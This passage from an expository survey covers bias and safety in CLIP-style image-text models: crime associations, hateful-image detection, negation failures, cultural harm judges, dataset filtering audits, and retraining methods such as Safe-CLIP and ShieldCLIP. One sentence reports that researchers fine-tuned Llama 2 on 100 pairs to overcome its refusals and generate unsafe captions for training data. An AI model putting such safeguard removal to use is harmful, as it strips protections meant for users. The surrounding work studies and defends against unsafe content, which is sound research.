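The association doesn't seem to come from captions about crime. The words "criminal" and "thief" don't appear in the 2.3 million phrases used to train the steering layers, and the separate text encoder places crime words no closer to "Black" than it places occupations. When the researchers gave the crime phrase only to the last two of the six steering layers, and "the person" to the others, 93% of the effect remained. All seven released versions of SteerViT, including those built on SigLIP and SigLIP 2, showed the effect, which ranged from 2.4 to 9.2 points.

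Four other systems that locate things from a phrase showed essentially no such effect, with results between −1.0 and 0.6 points. One of them, CLIPSeg, is built on CLIP. So a system with a CLIP-like encoder won't necessarily connect crime with Black faces, but clean training phrases may not prevent it.

SteerViT also cannot indicate that a phrase fits nobody, because its heatmap is a set of shares that always add up to 1, like the probabilities in zero-shot classification. The researchers tested whether the heatmap's flatness could separate reasonable requests, such as "the police officer", from requests for absent objects or for traits that no picture can show. The AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. For absent objects alone it was 0.31, because the heatmap became more concentrated when nothing matched.

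The scores before conversion to shares were more useful, with an AUROC of 0.88 for absent objects and 0.76 for separating phrases like "the criminal" from visible roles. The researchers retrained the steering layers with an added "none of these" output. AUROC rose to 0.997, and the crime effect fell from 9.2 to 1.4 points on the synthetic grids, but only from 2.6 to 1.8 on ordinary photographs. In the grids, the retrained model rejected 99.8% of the sensitive words from its training and 62% of new ones.

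### Using CLIP to find hateful images

Hateful pictures often rely on text, cartoons and shared jokes. Q16's raters saw very few such pictures, because Crone and colleagues had removed cartoons and pictures with prominent writing. In *Understanding and Detecting Hateful Content using Contrastive Learning*, González-Pizarro and Zannettou (2022) looked for antisemitic and Islamophobic images on /pol/, a 4chan discussion board known for such material.

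Two researchers used an automatic toxicity detector to narrow down 66 million posts, then chose 420 short hateful phrases by hand as reference points. They compared these phrases with 5.8 million images and treated a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more as a match. When they checked 2,000 of the images that matched at least one phrase, only 27.6% were hateful. Requiring a match with at least ten phrases raised the share to 54.1% and left about 21,000 images.

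The stricter rule had a reported accuracy of 81% on a test set with 892 hateful images and 3,158 others. A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 78% on the same images. The rule found 53% of the hateful images, so it caught around 470 and missed around 420. Of the images it flagged, 54% were hateful, which means it wrongly flagged around 400.

The two other detectors González-Pizarro and Zannettou tested had lower accuracy and more false alarms, though most versions found a larger share of the hateful images. But the comparison may favour CLIP, because they had used half of the test images to choose its threshold of 0.3, and the other half had already passed that threshold. The test images also don't represent the whole board, so the share of false alarms there could be different.

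Some of the mistakes show what affects the cosine. CLIP can read text in images, and the rule flagged a meme comparing Americans with Europeans, probably because the meme contained the name "Muhammad". Many other false alarms were screenshots with a lot of text. CLIP also placed a picture of a terrorist close to a phrase about Muslims, the same association that Hamidieh and colleagues later found with faces.

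González-Pizarro and Zannettou counted a picture of the cartoon character Pepe the Frog in a swastika T-shirt as a false alarm because their definition required clear hostility towards Jews. Many moderators would remove that picture. The researchers advise keeping people involved when a service uses CLIP for moderation.

### Why condemnation looks like endorsement

A poster against antisemitism may contain a swastika with a line through it. A history museum may display a Nazi flag, and a journalist may publish a screenshot of a racist post to expose it. Each picture shares most of its visible content with the material it opposes, and its caption is likely to share words too. The word "Nazi" accompanies pictures of flags both in museums and at rallies, so training is likely to place both kinds of picture near that word.

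Whether an image is hateful often depends on who posted it and why. The Nazis made gay prisoners in concentration camps wear a pink triangle, and gay rights activists later adopted it as a symbol of pride. The swastika is also a sacred symbol for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains. Surroundings such as a temple or a pride march may help an encoder tell these uses apart, but a close-up of the symbol has the same embedding no matter who shares it. González-Pizarro and Zannettou do not report how many of their false alarms involved quotation or criticism, so it is unknown how common this problem is in their data.

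A related weakness is the handling of negation in text. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* with NegBench, a test of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model has to choose the right description of a picture from four. The correct description may state what is in the picture, what isn't, or both. The best accuracy of any general-purpose CLIP model on ordinary pictures was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

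On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer stated what was present, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent, which is much worse than random guessing. Suppose a picture shows a dog, and the choices include "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" picks the second sentence, which is false, because "dog" matches the picture better than "cat" does.

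Negation reduced accuracy less in image search. Adding a statement such as "There is no car in the image" to an accurate caption lowered the share of searches that found the right picture in the top five by about 7 percentage points for three CLIP models. The rest of the caption was probably enough to find most of the pictures. On pairs of synthetic pictures that differed in a single object, the drop was 18 points for a CLIP variant trained to handle negation.

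Larger models did no better on the multiple-choice test, and neither did SigLIP. Pairing "violent" with "not violent" is therefore risky in a CLIP filter too, because if the encoder largely ignores "not", incidental differences in wording decide the classification. "A peaceful scene" would be a safer label to try, although many harmless pictures don't fit it.

This is partly because people seldom write captions about what is missing. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of captions contain negation. People also mention an absence mainly when a reader might expect the thing to be there. For example, "no helmet" tends to accompany photographs of motorcyclists, so a model trained on few such captions can learn to associate the phrase with motorcyclists without learning what "no" means.

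Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of synthetic captions with negation, which raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice test by 28% according to their abstract and 40% according to their introduction. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that scarce data is only part of the problem, because negation also depends on how a model defines and compares the relation between image and text. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some models trained on synthetic negation return images unrelated to the query. The paper looks instead for a direction in CLIP's existing embedding space that represents negation.

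These tests all cover negation in sentences. A line through a swastika is negation in a picture, which an encoder could handle better or worse than negation in text. NegBench also uses objects and medical findings rather than hateful symbols. It gives good reason to expect that encoders will have trouble recognizing condemnation, but it doesn't measure how much.

### One picture, several cultures

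Whether a gesture is an insult can depend on the country, but an ordinary CLIP score doesn't account for where the viewer lives. An engineer could write "offensive in India" as a label, but the label's embedding would depend on what people wrote about India and offence in the training captions, which are mostly in English.

*VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses written rules instead of similarity. One model describes the picture, including its implied meaning, and a language model checks the description against the rules of a particular platform or country. People can read the rules, and an operator can change them without retraining a model. Bao and colleagues report accuracy up to 54.3% higher than existing tools. They also found inconsistent or disputable labels in five public test sets, and the maintainers of two have confirmed corrections.

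A language model still needs local knowledge to tell what a picture means in a given place. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 10,709 prompts for image generators. Each describes a scene that looks ordinary to most people but has a harmful meaning in one of six regions. The scene may, for example, include a coded political symbol or insult a religion. Another 2,648 prompts, used as controls, describe harm that people can recognise without local knowledge.

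To build the set, the team collected symbols and practices from sources such as registers of hate symbols and court cases. Each item needed at least two independent sources and the approval of two student researchers for the region, at least one of them a native speaker of a language used there. A language model then wrote the scenes, and at least one native speaker confirmed that each prompt the team kept was harmful in its region.

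The judges that scored the prompts were all the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions. Six versions received the persona of a cultural anthropologist and a general description of one region's history and norms. A "culture-blind" version received the same task without either. Each judge read a summary of the scene, not a picture, and scored it from 0 to 10 for a named type of harm, such as hate or violence.

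| Prompts | Judge with the region's persona minus culture-blind judge |
|---|---|
| Culture-specific | +0.82 (7.74 against 6.92) |
| Controls | −0.02 |

The culture-blind judge scored culture-specific harm 0.82 points lower than the judges given cultural personas did, and the controls show that the personas didn't simply raise the model's scores for all content. The gap was concentrated in political, hateful, religious, violent and sexual content, and was near zero or negative for self-harm and fraud.

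A score of 6.92 is high for scenes that are supposed to look harmless. Jang and colleagues note that the instructions named the type of harm to look for, which probably helped the culture-blind judge. The native speakers confirmed that the prompts were harmful but did not give the 7.74 score, so the experiment can't show which judge's score is closer to what people in the region would give.

A further test suggests that the judges used the regional knowledge itself. The East Asian judge gave its region's prompts an average score of 7.67 with the description of East Asia, 7.45 with no description and 7.16 with the description of Europe. The gap also varied by model, from 0.06 to 0.82 when the team repeated the East Asian comparison with eight other models. With GPT-5.4 it was 0.40, but the persona also raised that model's scores for the controls by 0.20, so only about half of the increase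 was specific to culture.

Filters in five image-generation systems missed most of this material. On a subset of the culture-specific prompts, 96.3% passed both the text filter and the image filter. Jang and colleagues did not score images by CLIP similarity in their main comparison, so the gap of 0.82 does not show how large a CLIP filter's error would be. The prompts are all in English, and the regions do not include Africa, Central Asia or Oceania.

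Ignoring culture can also make a judge too strict. On an older set of prompts, a conventional judge with one fixed standard gave requests for health advice an average harm score of 6.8. The judges for North America and South Asia gave the same requests 3.2, and the judge for East Asia gave them 4.1.

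## Filtering training data by similarity

How well an encoder works across cultures depends partly on the pictures and captions in its training data. To build the best-known public collections, engineers downloaded picture–caption pairs and used an existing CLIP model to discard most of them. This kind of filter compares each picture with its own caption and keeps the pair if their cosine similarity is above a cut-off. Although it has no list of forbidden concepts, it affects what a model trained on the remaining pairs learns about words such as "violent" and "sexual".

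### Scoring a picture against its own caption

Suppose the wrestling photograph appears on two web pages. One captions it "two wrestlers grappling on a mat", which has a cosine of 0.31 with the picture. The other captions it "Dan at the county finals", which has a cosine of 0.21. A filter with a cut-off of 0.28 keeps the first pair and drops the second. Both captions are true, but the second depends on knowledge that isn't in the picture.

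The cosines are invented, but the cut-off of 0.28 is the one *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used for English captions. The earlier *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) dropped every pair below 0.3, a figure the team chose by inspecting examples. For all other captions, *LAION-5B* used a multilingual version of CLIP and a cut-off of 0.26. It started with about 50 billion images and removed around 90% of them.

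The DataComp project ranks image–text pairs by cosine similarity and keeps the top 30%. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), the resulting cut-off is 0.281 with a small version of OpenAI's CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. Ranking removes the need for a fixed cosine cut-off, which would mean different things in different encoders, but someone still has to choose what percentage to keep.

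Small changes to a cut-off matter because cosine similarity is linked to pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often an image and caption occur together than they would by chance. In a perfectly trained model with a temperature of 0.01, lowering the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 makes the minimum ratio to chance about seven times lower.

A caption can get a high score without describing the scene. CLIP can read printed words, so a picture of a poster can match a caption that merely repeats the poster's text. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) tested a remedy on LAION-2B by removing every image in which software detected text, then keeping pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a high score for visual appeal. Removing duplicates left about 107 million pairs, and a CLIP model trained on these still performed well.

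### One model chooses the data for the next

OpenAI built the dataset for the first CLIP from about 500,000 search queries, with up to 20,000 image–text pairs for each, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* recounts. LAION then used CLIP to select its own data and trained new CLIP models on the result. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained their image generator on parts of LAION-5B, including a subset that another CLIP-based program had picked for visual appeal. Stable Diffusion therefore learned from pictures selected partly with CLIP, and its safety checker also uses CLIP to determine which generated pictures users may see.

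Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset filtered with CLIP takes on CLIP's flaws and biases. The example of the invented groups A and B shows how this could happen. "Thief" was six times as common beside group A's pictures as beside group B's, so a perfectly trained model placed group A's pictures 0.018 closer to the word.

Suppose an engineer uses that model as a filter with a cut-off of 0.28. Among pictures whose captions mention a thief, assume the cosines are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a mean of 0.268 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The filter keeps 38% of these image–caption pairs for group A and 23% for group B. If all other captions pass equally often for both groups, "thief" is now about ten times as common beside group A's pictures as beside group B's, up from six times. A second model trained on the filtered data would learn a gap of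 about 0.023 between the groups' average cosines, instead of 0.018.

LAION and DataComp both collected new material from the web and filtered it with OpenAI's models, rather than refiltering an already filtered dataset. The gap would therefore not automatically widen with each new dataset, but it could if each new model selected the training data for its successor.

Some developers now train models specifically for filtering. *HyperCLIP* (2024) describes these "data filtering networks", which are CLIP models trained on high-quality pairs and then used to sort a larger pool. One was first trained on 357 million pairs that people had verified, so human judgment again shapes the filtering. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model that does better on standard tests isn't always a better filter.

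### The DataComp audit

Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering step on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the project's collection of web data, and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million. They then compared the share of each kind of pair that the filter kept.

Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. 61% of captions with "woman" or "women" passed, about twice the overall rate, so the filter doesn't reject identity words in general. The researchers ignored "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes.

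The filter also favoured some stereotypical combinations. Captions with the word "queen" passed more often if they also contained a word for women, and captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also contained a word for men. We would expect this pattern from the example of the thief. However, Hong and colleagues picked out the words with the largest gaps, and some of these, such as "Texas" and "comfortable", don't fit any obvious stereotype.

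About 48% of English captions passed the filter, the highest rate of any language. Spanish, Dutch and French were among the languages with the next highest rates. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample before filtering. Since 30% of all captions passed, this implies that English made up about 57% of the captions after filtering, and that only about one in five captions in other languages passed.

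A filter trained on English text will almost inevitably favor English captions. Hong and colleagues extend the criticism to LAION's multilingual data, but LAION filtered that data with a multilingual encoder and a separate cut-off, so the pass rates could be quite different. Among English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western websites was smaller, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates.

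Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Stock photo sellers have a strong reason to describe their pictures literally, because customers find them by searching. The filter also favoured a marketplace for teaching materials, where many of the pictures are worksheets. This may be partly because CLIP responds to printed text.

### Exclusion amplification

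To study faces, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 pictures and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards.

Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification". A group already under-represented in the raw data also has a lower pass rate, so its share shrinks further. The new ratio between two groups is the old ratio multiplied by the ratio of their pass rates. Here the male pass rate was about 1.15 times the female one, so the male-to-female ratio rose from 1.421 to about 1.64. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but the filter is so strict that this noticeably changes what remains.

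They checked the result with a second method, which compares each face's CLIP embedding with those of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. It assigns each face to the most common group among its nearest neighbours.

| Method of guessing gender | Surplus of male faces before filtering | Surplus after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 42.1% | 63.9% |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's space | 25.6% | 39.3% |

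The pattern also varied with age. Among people who looked under 20, girls outnumbered boys, and pictures of girls passed the filter more often. Among people who looked older, the same was true of men.

The results for race follow a different pattern. Faces that the second method grouped as Black had the highest pass rate, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. White faces were the majority before filtering (66.8%), so the filter slightly reduced their share relative to Black and Latino faces, which lessened those two groups' exclusion rather than amplifying it. The pass rate was higher for Black men (0.35) than for Black women (0.29).

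Software estimated which of these groups each person belonged to. In a test on 160 photographs with known answers, the second method identified race correctly in 90.6% of the photographs, but in only 65% of those showing Latina women. This method also uses CLIP's embeddings, so its results reflect how CLIP groups faces, which may differ from how the people pictured identify themselves.

The audit doesn't show that a person's appearance caused a picture to fail. Some groups may appear more often on websites with poor captions, and any filter that removes poor captions would then remove more of their pictures. Language could explain part of the low pass rate for Asian faces, if many of their captions are in Asian languages. Separating these causes would require comparing similar pictures with equally good captions in the same language. Whatever the cause, the filtered training data contains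 fewer examples from groups with low pass rates.

### Explicit material that passed both filters

CommonPool went through a safety filter before the similarity filter. The *DataComp* team used one classifier to find obscene or threatening captions and another, trained on CLIP embeddings, to find explicit pictures. Together these removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs.

Hong and colleagues used a commercial database to look up the websites behind about 400,000 of the remaining pairs. The database listed the sites behind 4,104 of these pairs as NSFW, a category that includes violence and extremism as well as pornography. The similarity filter kept 1,038 of the 4,104, or 25%, only slightly below the overall rate of 30%.

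The researchers then read the captions from these sites and found 211 that were sexually explicit. Eleven of them also passed the similarity filter, including one about secretly filming someone in the shower. The filter removed the other 95%, although it wasn't designed to remove explicit captions. But it selects for captions that accurately describe their pictures, even when both are explicit.

At the same rate, about 350,000 explicit captions would remain in the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 250,000 to 450,000, which is too narrow for an estimate based on a count of eleven. A standard calculation gives roughly 180,000 to 630,000. They checked captions but chose not to look at the pictures. The true number is probably higher than their estimate, because they checked only English captions from sites already listed as NSFW.

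LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found that it linked to thousands of images of child sexual abuse that filtering had missed. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion image–text pairs.

### Accuracy and the meaning of "quality"

Defenders of filtering can point to better models. *DataComp* compared CLIP models with the same architecture and amount of computation, trained on different datasets:

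| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unpublished data | 0.4 billion | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

DataComp-1B combines a similarity filter with another selection method. Training on it gave accuracy 6.9 percentage points higher than training on the unfiltered pool, which gave about 72.3%. LAION-2B-en gave a figure close to the unfiltered pool's, so a similarity cut-off alone may not bring a large gain, though the two datasets began with different downloads.

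Hong and colleagues object that "quality" is not inherent in the data. Whoever designs a filter decides what the data should be good for. DataComp's 38 main tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise objects and match captions, and the project reported its fairness tests separately. Some developers tie the data to a benchmark even more directly. Before applying a data filtering network, *HyperCLIP* kept only English captions that contained words from ImageNet's category names.

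An experiment at Google DeepMind supports this objection. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained the same kind of model on two sets of 5 billion English image–text pairs, one chosen by CLIP and the other at random. The CLIP-filtered set gave better results on ImageNet and similar tests but worse results on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects from around the world. Because the two sets matched in language and size, neither factor can explain the difference.

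Doing well on these tests seems to require rare material. When Wang and colleagues increased their unfiltered data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, their largest model's error rate on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. On a test of identifying where photographs of homes were taken, it fell from 59.1% to 53.7%.

The choice of language involves a similar trade-off. *No Filter* (2024) compared English captions with captions from around the world translated into English, after applying quality filters to both. The worldwide data raised accuracy on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from many countries, from 46.1% to 48.3%. But the same data lowered the share of pictures matched to the right caption on a standard test from 56.7% to 52.8%.

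Some of this value comes from the captions themselves. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) kept a set of training images fixed and replaced their translated captions with model-written ones. ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, although performance at matching pictures with captions improved.

The evidence that filtering increases social bias is weaker. Ghate and colleagues found the strongest associations with pleasant and unpleasant things in models trained on data selected by a data filtering network. Their estimate for those models was 0.61 above the baseline, compared with 0.33 for LAION and 0.31 for MetaCLIP, which balances its data by counting words. But the estimate pools tests of race, gender and age with tests of whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects, so a model could score higher partly because it has learned more about flowers.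 The baseline dataset was also unusual because its makers had replaced people's names with a generic word.

An unfiltered dataset is not neutral either, because it reproduces whatever people happened to put online. A filter is easier to defend if its designers test it on the uses they intend and publish pass rates for the people and places it affects.

### How developers filter data in 2025 and 2026

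Similarity filtering is still common. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) calls using a pretrained model such as OpenAI's CLIP a popular way to select pairs. According to *HQ-CLIP* (2025), similarity thresholds typically keep 10–30% of the original data. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested selecting pairs by how informative their captions were, but this did no better than selecting them by the ordinary CLIP score.

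Older filtering choices also affect newer datasets. *TuringViT* (2026) takes pictures from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, so an earlier CLIP model has already removed most of the pictures on the web. It then generates several captions for each remaining picture and ranks them by a relative score, rather than relying on absolute cosine similarity alone. The new captions can correct bad descriptions but can't restore pictures that the first filter discarded.

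*Trust the Model* (2025) instead used a small vision-language model to rate the pairs. It reports that the selected captions matched their pictures better, but one of its measures was CLIP similarity, so a filter that favored the same pairs as CLIP would score well on it. It also warns that strict filtering may reduce diversity. In the self-filtering method, a CLIP model selects its own data as it trains, without a pretrained model to rate the pairs. This removes the dependence on OpenAI's model but makes the feedback more direct, since the new model's early associations can influence which data it trains on next.

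Wang and colleagues built their 100-billion-pair dataset without a quality or language filter, but they still removed harmful images with Google's SafeSearch, a commercial classifier.

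## Retraining the space to move unsafe content

Removing explicit pictures from a model's training data doesn't stop the model from returning them in a search. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's CLIP with a model trained on DataComp-1B, an NSFW-filtered dataset. They mixed 1,000 images of nudity with 10,000 random ones from LAION-400M and searched the mixture with sexual captions. The top result was unsafe in 57.1% of searches with OpenAI's model and 55.6% with the DataComp model.

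They change the distances between embeddings. They train a finished CLIP model a little further (fine-tuning) so that a violent or sexual item gets nearly the same embedding as a harmless item with a similar subject. A search engine or image generator that uses the encoder should then produce harmless results without a list of forbidden words or a threshold.

### How Safe-CLIP works

The training data consist of sets of four: a harmless caption, its picture, and an unsafe version of each. The harmless captions and pictures come from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Meta's language model Llama 2 wrote the unsafe captions after fine-tuning on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, which was enough to overcome its refusals. An image generator adapted for NSFW content then made pictures from the unsafe captions. The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 sets.

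Let t be a safe caption and t* its unsafe version. Write T₀ for the original text encoder, which stays fixed, and T for the copy that training changes. The aim is

$$T(t^*)\approx T_0(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad T(t)\approx T_0(t)$$

where ≈ means a high cosine similarity. The first condition moves unsafe captions to where their safe partners were. The second keeps safe captions in place, so that programs built for the original CLIP still work. The same conditions apply to pictures.

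The loss has two terms for each condition. One rewards a high cosine similarity between the new embedding and its target. The other is a contrastive loss like CLIP's. For example, an unsafe caption has to match its safe partner's picture better than it matches the other safe pictures in the batch.

The table shows how often the top search result was unsafe. The last two columns cover the reverse searches, which use an unsafe picture to find a caption.

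| Source of the unsafe pictures | Text query, CLIP | Text query, Safe-CLIP | Picture query, CLIP | Picture query, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's nudity images | 57.1% | 8.4% | 65.6% | 28.8% |
| Pornographic web images | 55.2% | 9.8% | 57.4% | 24.7% |
| Socio-Moral Image Database | 47.8% | 16.7% | 41.4% | 34.5% |

The method worked best on nudity. The rate fell by only 7 points when the queries were pictures from the third source, which covers harm, inequality and discrimination. Poppi and colleagues write that the reductions exceed 45 points for text queries and 30 for picture queries in all three settings, but their table contradicts this for the third source.

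They also put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion. On captions from ViSU's test set, the share of generated pictures that NudeNet or Q16 flagged fell from 26.2% to 3.6%. On I2P, a set of prompts people wrote for image generators, it fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. The retraining therefore seems to work much better on text that resembles its training data.

### Keeping unsafe content in a separate region

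Safe-CLIP aims to erase the links between unsafe captions and unsafe pictures, but it only weakened them. In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues used unsafe captions to search a mixture of safe and unsafe pictures from the ViSU dataset. The matching unsafe picture came first in 47.7% of searches with Safe-CLIP, compared with 68.4% with the original CLIP.

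Their own model, HySAC, arranges content in hyperbolic space instead of trying to erase any of it. The available room in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits hierarchies, with general ideas near the centre and specific ones further out. The researchers treat an unsafe item as a more specific version of its safe partner. Training places safe captions closest to the centre, followed by safe pictures, unsafe captions and unsafe pictures. Each safe picture also defines a cone that opens outwards, and the loss penalises the model when the paired unsafe caption lies outside it.

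To get safe results, HySAC moves a query in a straight line towards the centre of the space until it reaches the region for safe items. With unsafe captions as queries, it put the matching safe picture first in 30.5% of searches, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. HySAC can also steer queries towards unsafe content. When the researchers did this with unsafe captions, the matching unsafe picture came first in 81.1% of searches.

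Distance from the centre can also be used to classify images as safe or unsafe. On a test of 442 images from mixed sources, HySAC missed 6.8% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. Stable Diffusion's safety checker missed 22.1% and wrongly flagged 2.0%. The paper reports higher accuracy for HySAC, 78.9% against 77.8%, but these figures don't match the error rates. If half the images are safe, as the paper says, HySAC's error rates imply an accuracy of about 88%.

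Existing programs can't simply switch to HySAC because they expect embeddings arranged as in the original CLIP. For this reason, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, call hyperbolic models currently incompatible with downstream applications and return to ordinary embeddings.

### Choosing a closer safe target

Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage from Safe-CLIP to its fixed pairs. In one ViSU pair, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and the safe caption describes a cake next to some fruit. Training pulls the gun caption's embedding towards the cake caption's. If another caption in the batch describes a child sitting at a table, training also pushes the gun caption's embedding away from the picture of that child, even though that picture would be a better match than the cake.

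SafeR-CLIP replaces the assigned partner with the closest safe caption in the dataset, as measured by the original CLIP. It also changes the contrastive loss. For an unsafe picture, let c₁ be the cosine between its new embedding and its unsafe caption, and c₂ the cosine with the chosen safe caption. The loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{c_1-c_2}\right)$$

The loss falls as the picture's embedding moves from the unsafe caption towards the safe one. The loss includes no other captions, so training no longer pushes the picture away from them. Training starts with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds harder ones later.

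The main benefit is in ordinary recognition. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 11 standard tests, with Safe-CLIP retrained under the same settings.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned only on ViSU's safe half | 67.3% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% |

SafeR-CLIP recovers 8.0 of the 22.1 points that Safe-CLIP loses. Fine-tuning on only the harmless pictures and captions lowers the score by 7.0 points, so moving unsafe content doesn't cause all of the loss. A narrow set of training pictures seems to be part of the cause.

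SafeR-CLIP was safer than Safe-CLIP in searches but hardly any safer in image generation. With Stable Diffusion and the I2P prompts, the average NSFW score was 16.0 for SafeR-CLIP and 16.1 for Safe-CLIP.

### Labelling captions and pictures separately

An unsafe caption doesn't always produce an unsafe picture. When 20 people checked 1,000 sets from ViSU, they judged only 73.2% of the pictures made from unsafe captions to be unsafe. Safe-CLIP's training moved the embeddings of the remaining pictures too.

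In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) built ViSUv2, a dataset of 195,000 sets with a separate label for each generated caption and picture. The caption and picture were both unsafe in only 52.3% of the pairs. In one of the other pairs, adding the concept "dumb" to a caption about a baseball player produced an offensive sentence but an ordinary baseball picture.

ShieldCLIP's training depends on these labels. It keeps safe items where the original CLIP put them, even if a language model or image generator made them, and moves unsafe items towards their harmless originals. If only one half of a generated pair is unsafe, training moves only that half. If both are unsafe, an extra term keeps them close to each other as they move.

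The table compares the models using measurements from the ShieldCLIP paper, which differ from those in the earlier papers. LlavaGuard is a separate safety classifier. The last column averages the scores on that paper's six recognition tests.

| Encoder | I2P pictures flagged by NudeNet or Q16 | I2P pictures flagged by LlavaGuard | Unsafe top result for ViSU captions | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
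| Original CLIP | 38.1% | 24.8% | 90.9% | 80.2% |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 11.5% | 51.4% | 73.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8% | 8.7% | 37.1% | 77.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 1.8% | 14.4% | 78.6% |

The new data and the new method each helped without the other. Training with Safe-CLIP's method on the new ViSUv2 data lowered the figure in the first column to 8.1%, and training with ShieldCLIP's method on the old ViSU pictures and captions lowered it to 7.4%.

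The developers still had to decide how much accuracy to give up for safety, so they tried several weightings of the loss terms. The weighting that most favoured moving unsafe content reduced the share of harmful pictures generated from ViSUv2 prompts to 0.7%, but it made generated pictures less realistic and less faithful to their prompts. The weighting that most favoured preservation left 3.3%. They chose one in between, which gave 1.0%. This choice resembles setting a threshold, except that a service using the finished encoder can't adjust it.

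### Who decided what "unsafe" means

All four models depend on a list of categories, a language model that wrote examples, and software that labelled or scored the results.

| Model | Categories | Writer of the unsafe captions | Main automatic judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 20, from *Safe Latent Diffusion* | Llama 2, tuned on 100 pairs | GPT-3.5, NudeNet, Q16 |
| HySAC | The same 20 | The same, through ViSU | ViSU's own labels |
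| SafeR-CLIP | The same 20 | The same for training; Llama 3 for a new test | NudeNet, Q16, Llama 3.1 |
| ShieldCLIP | 28 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1, NudeNet, Q16, LlavaGuard |

The 20 categories include "blood", "weapons", "suffering" and "theft". They cover what a picture shows, regardless of its purpose, so a photograph of surgery or a famine could fall under them. In SafeR-CLIP's new test set, a caption describing a table with a vase of flowers becomes unsafe when a handgun is added to the table.

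ShieldCLIP's retraining is meant to remove harm from CLIP, but its developers used CLIP itself to help define eight extra categories of harm. They grouped 578 concepts from an earlier dataset by their CLIP embeddings, picked the eight groups furthest from the existing categories by CLIP's distances, and named them with ChatGPT's help.

One of these groups, "discrimination", contains "homophobia" and "transphobia" but also "LGBTQ+ individuals". For each harmless caption, the software picked one of the 50 concepts closest to it and prompted Llama 3.1 to write an NSFW version containing that concept. The same language model then labelled the result as safe or unsafe, with a prompt that defined neither word. If it labelled harmless sentences about gay people as unsafe, training would move those sentences towards ones that don't mention gay people. The paper's recognition tests cover subjects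 such as food, scenery and everyday objects, so they can't show whether this happened.

Automatic safety ratings can differ widely. In the *Safe-CLIP* tests, one classifier labelled 52.8% of the I2P prompts NSFW, while GPT-3.5 labelled 13.9% NSFW. The labels in ViSUv2 have better support, as they matched the majority view of three people for 86% of captions and 81% of pictures. NudeNet and Q16 were used both to label ShieldCLIP's training pictures and to score its main results, which could inflate those results. However, LlavaGuard, which was not used for labelling, ranked the encoders in the same order. In 400 blind comparisons, people also preferred ShieldCLIP's pictures to Safe-CLIP's for safety, with Safe-CLIP receiving 11.9% of the preference when ties were split equally.

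In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of harm comes from classifiers and language models trained on web data, and that it may carry cultural and social biases and could marginalise some communities. *Safe-CLIP* gives a similar warning about Llama 2 and ViSU.

### Weakening links to race and gender

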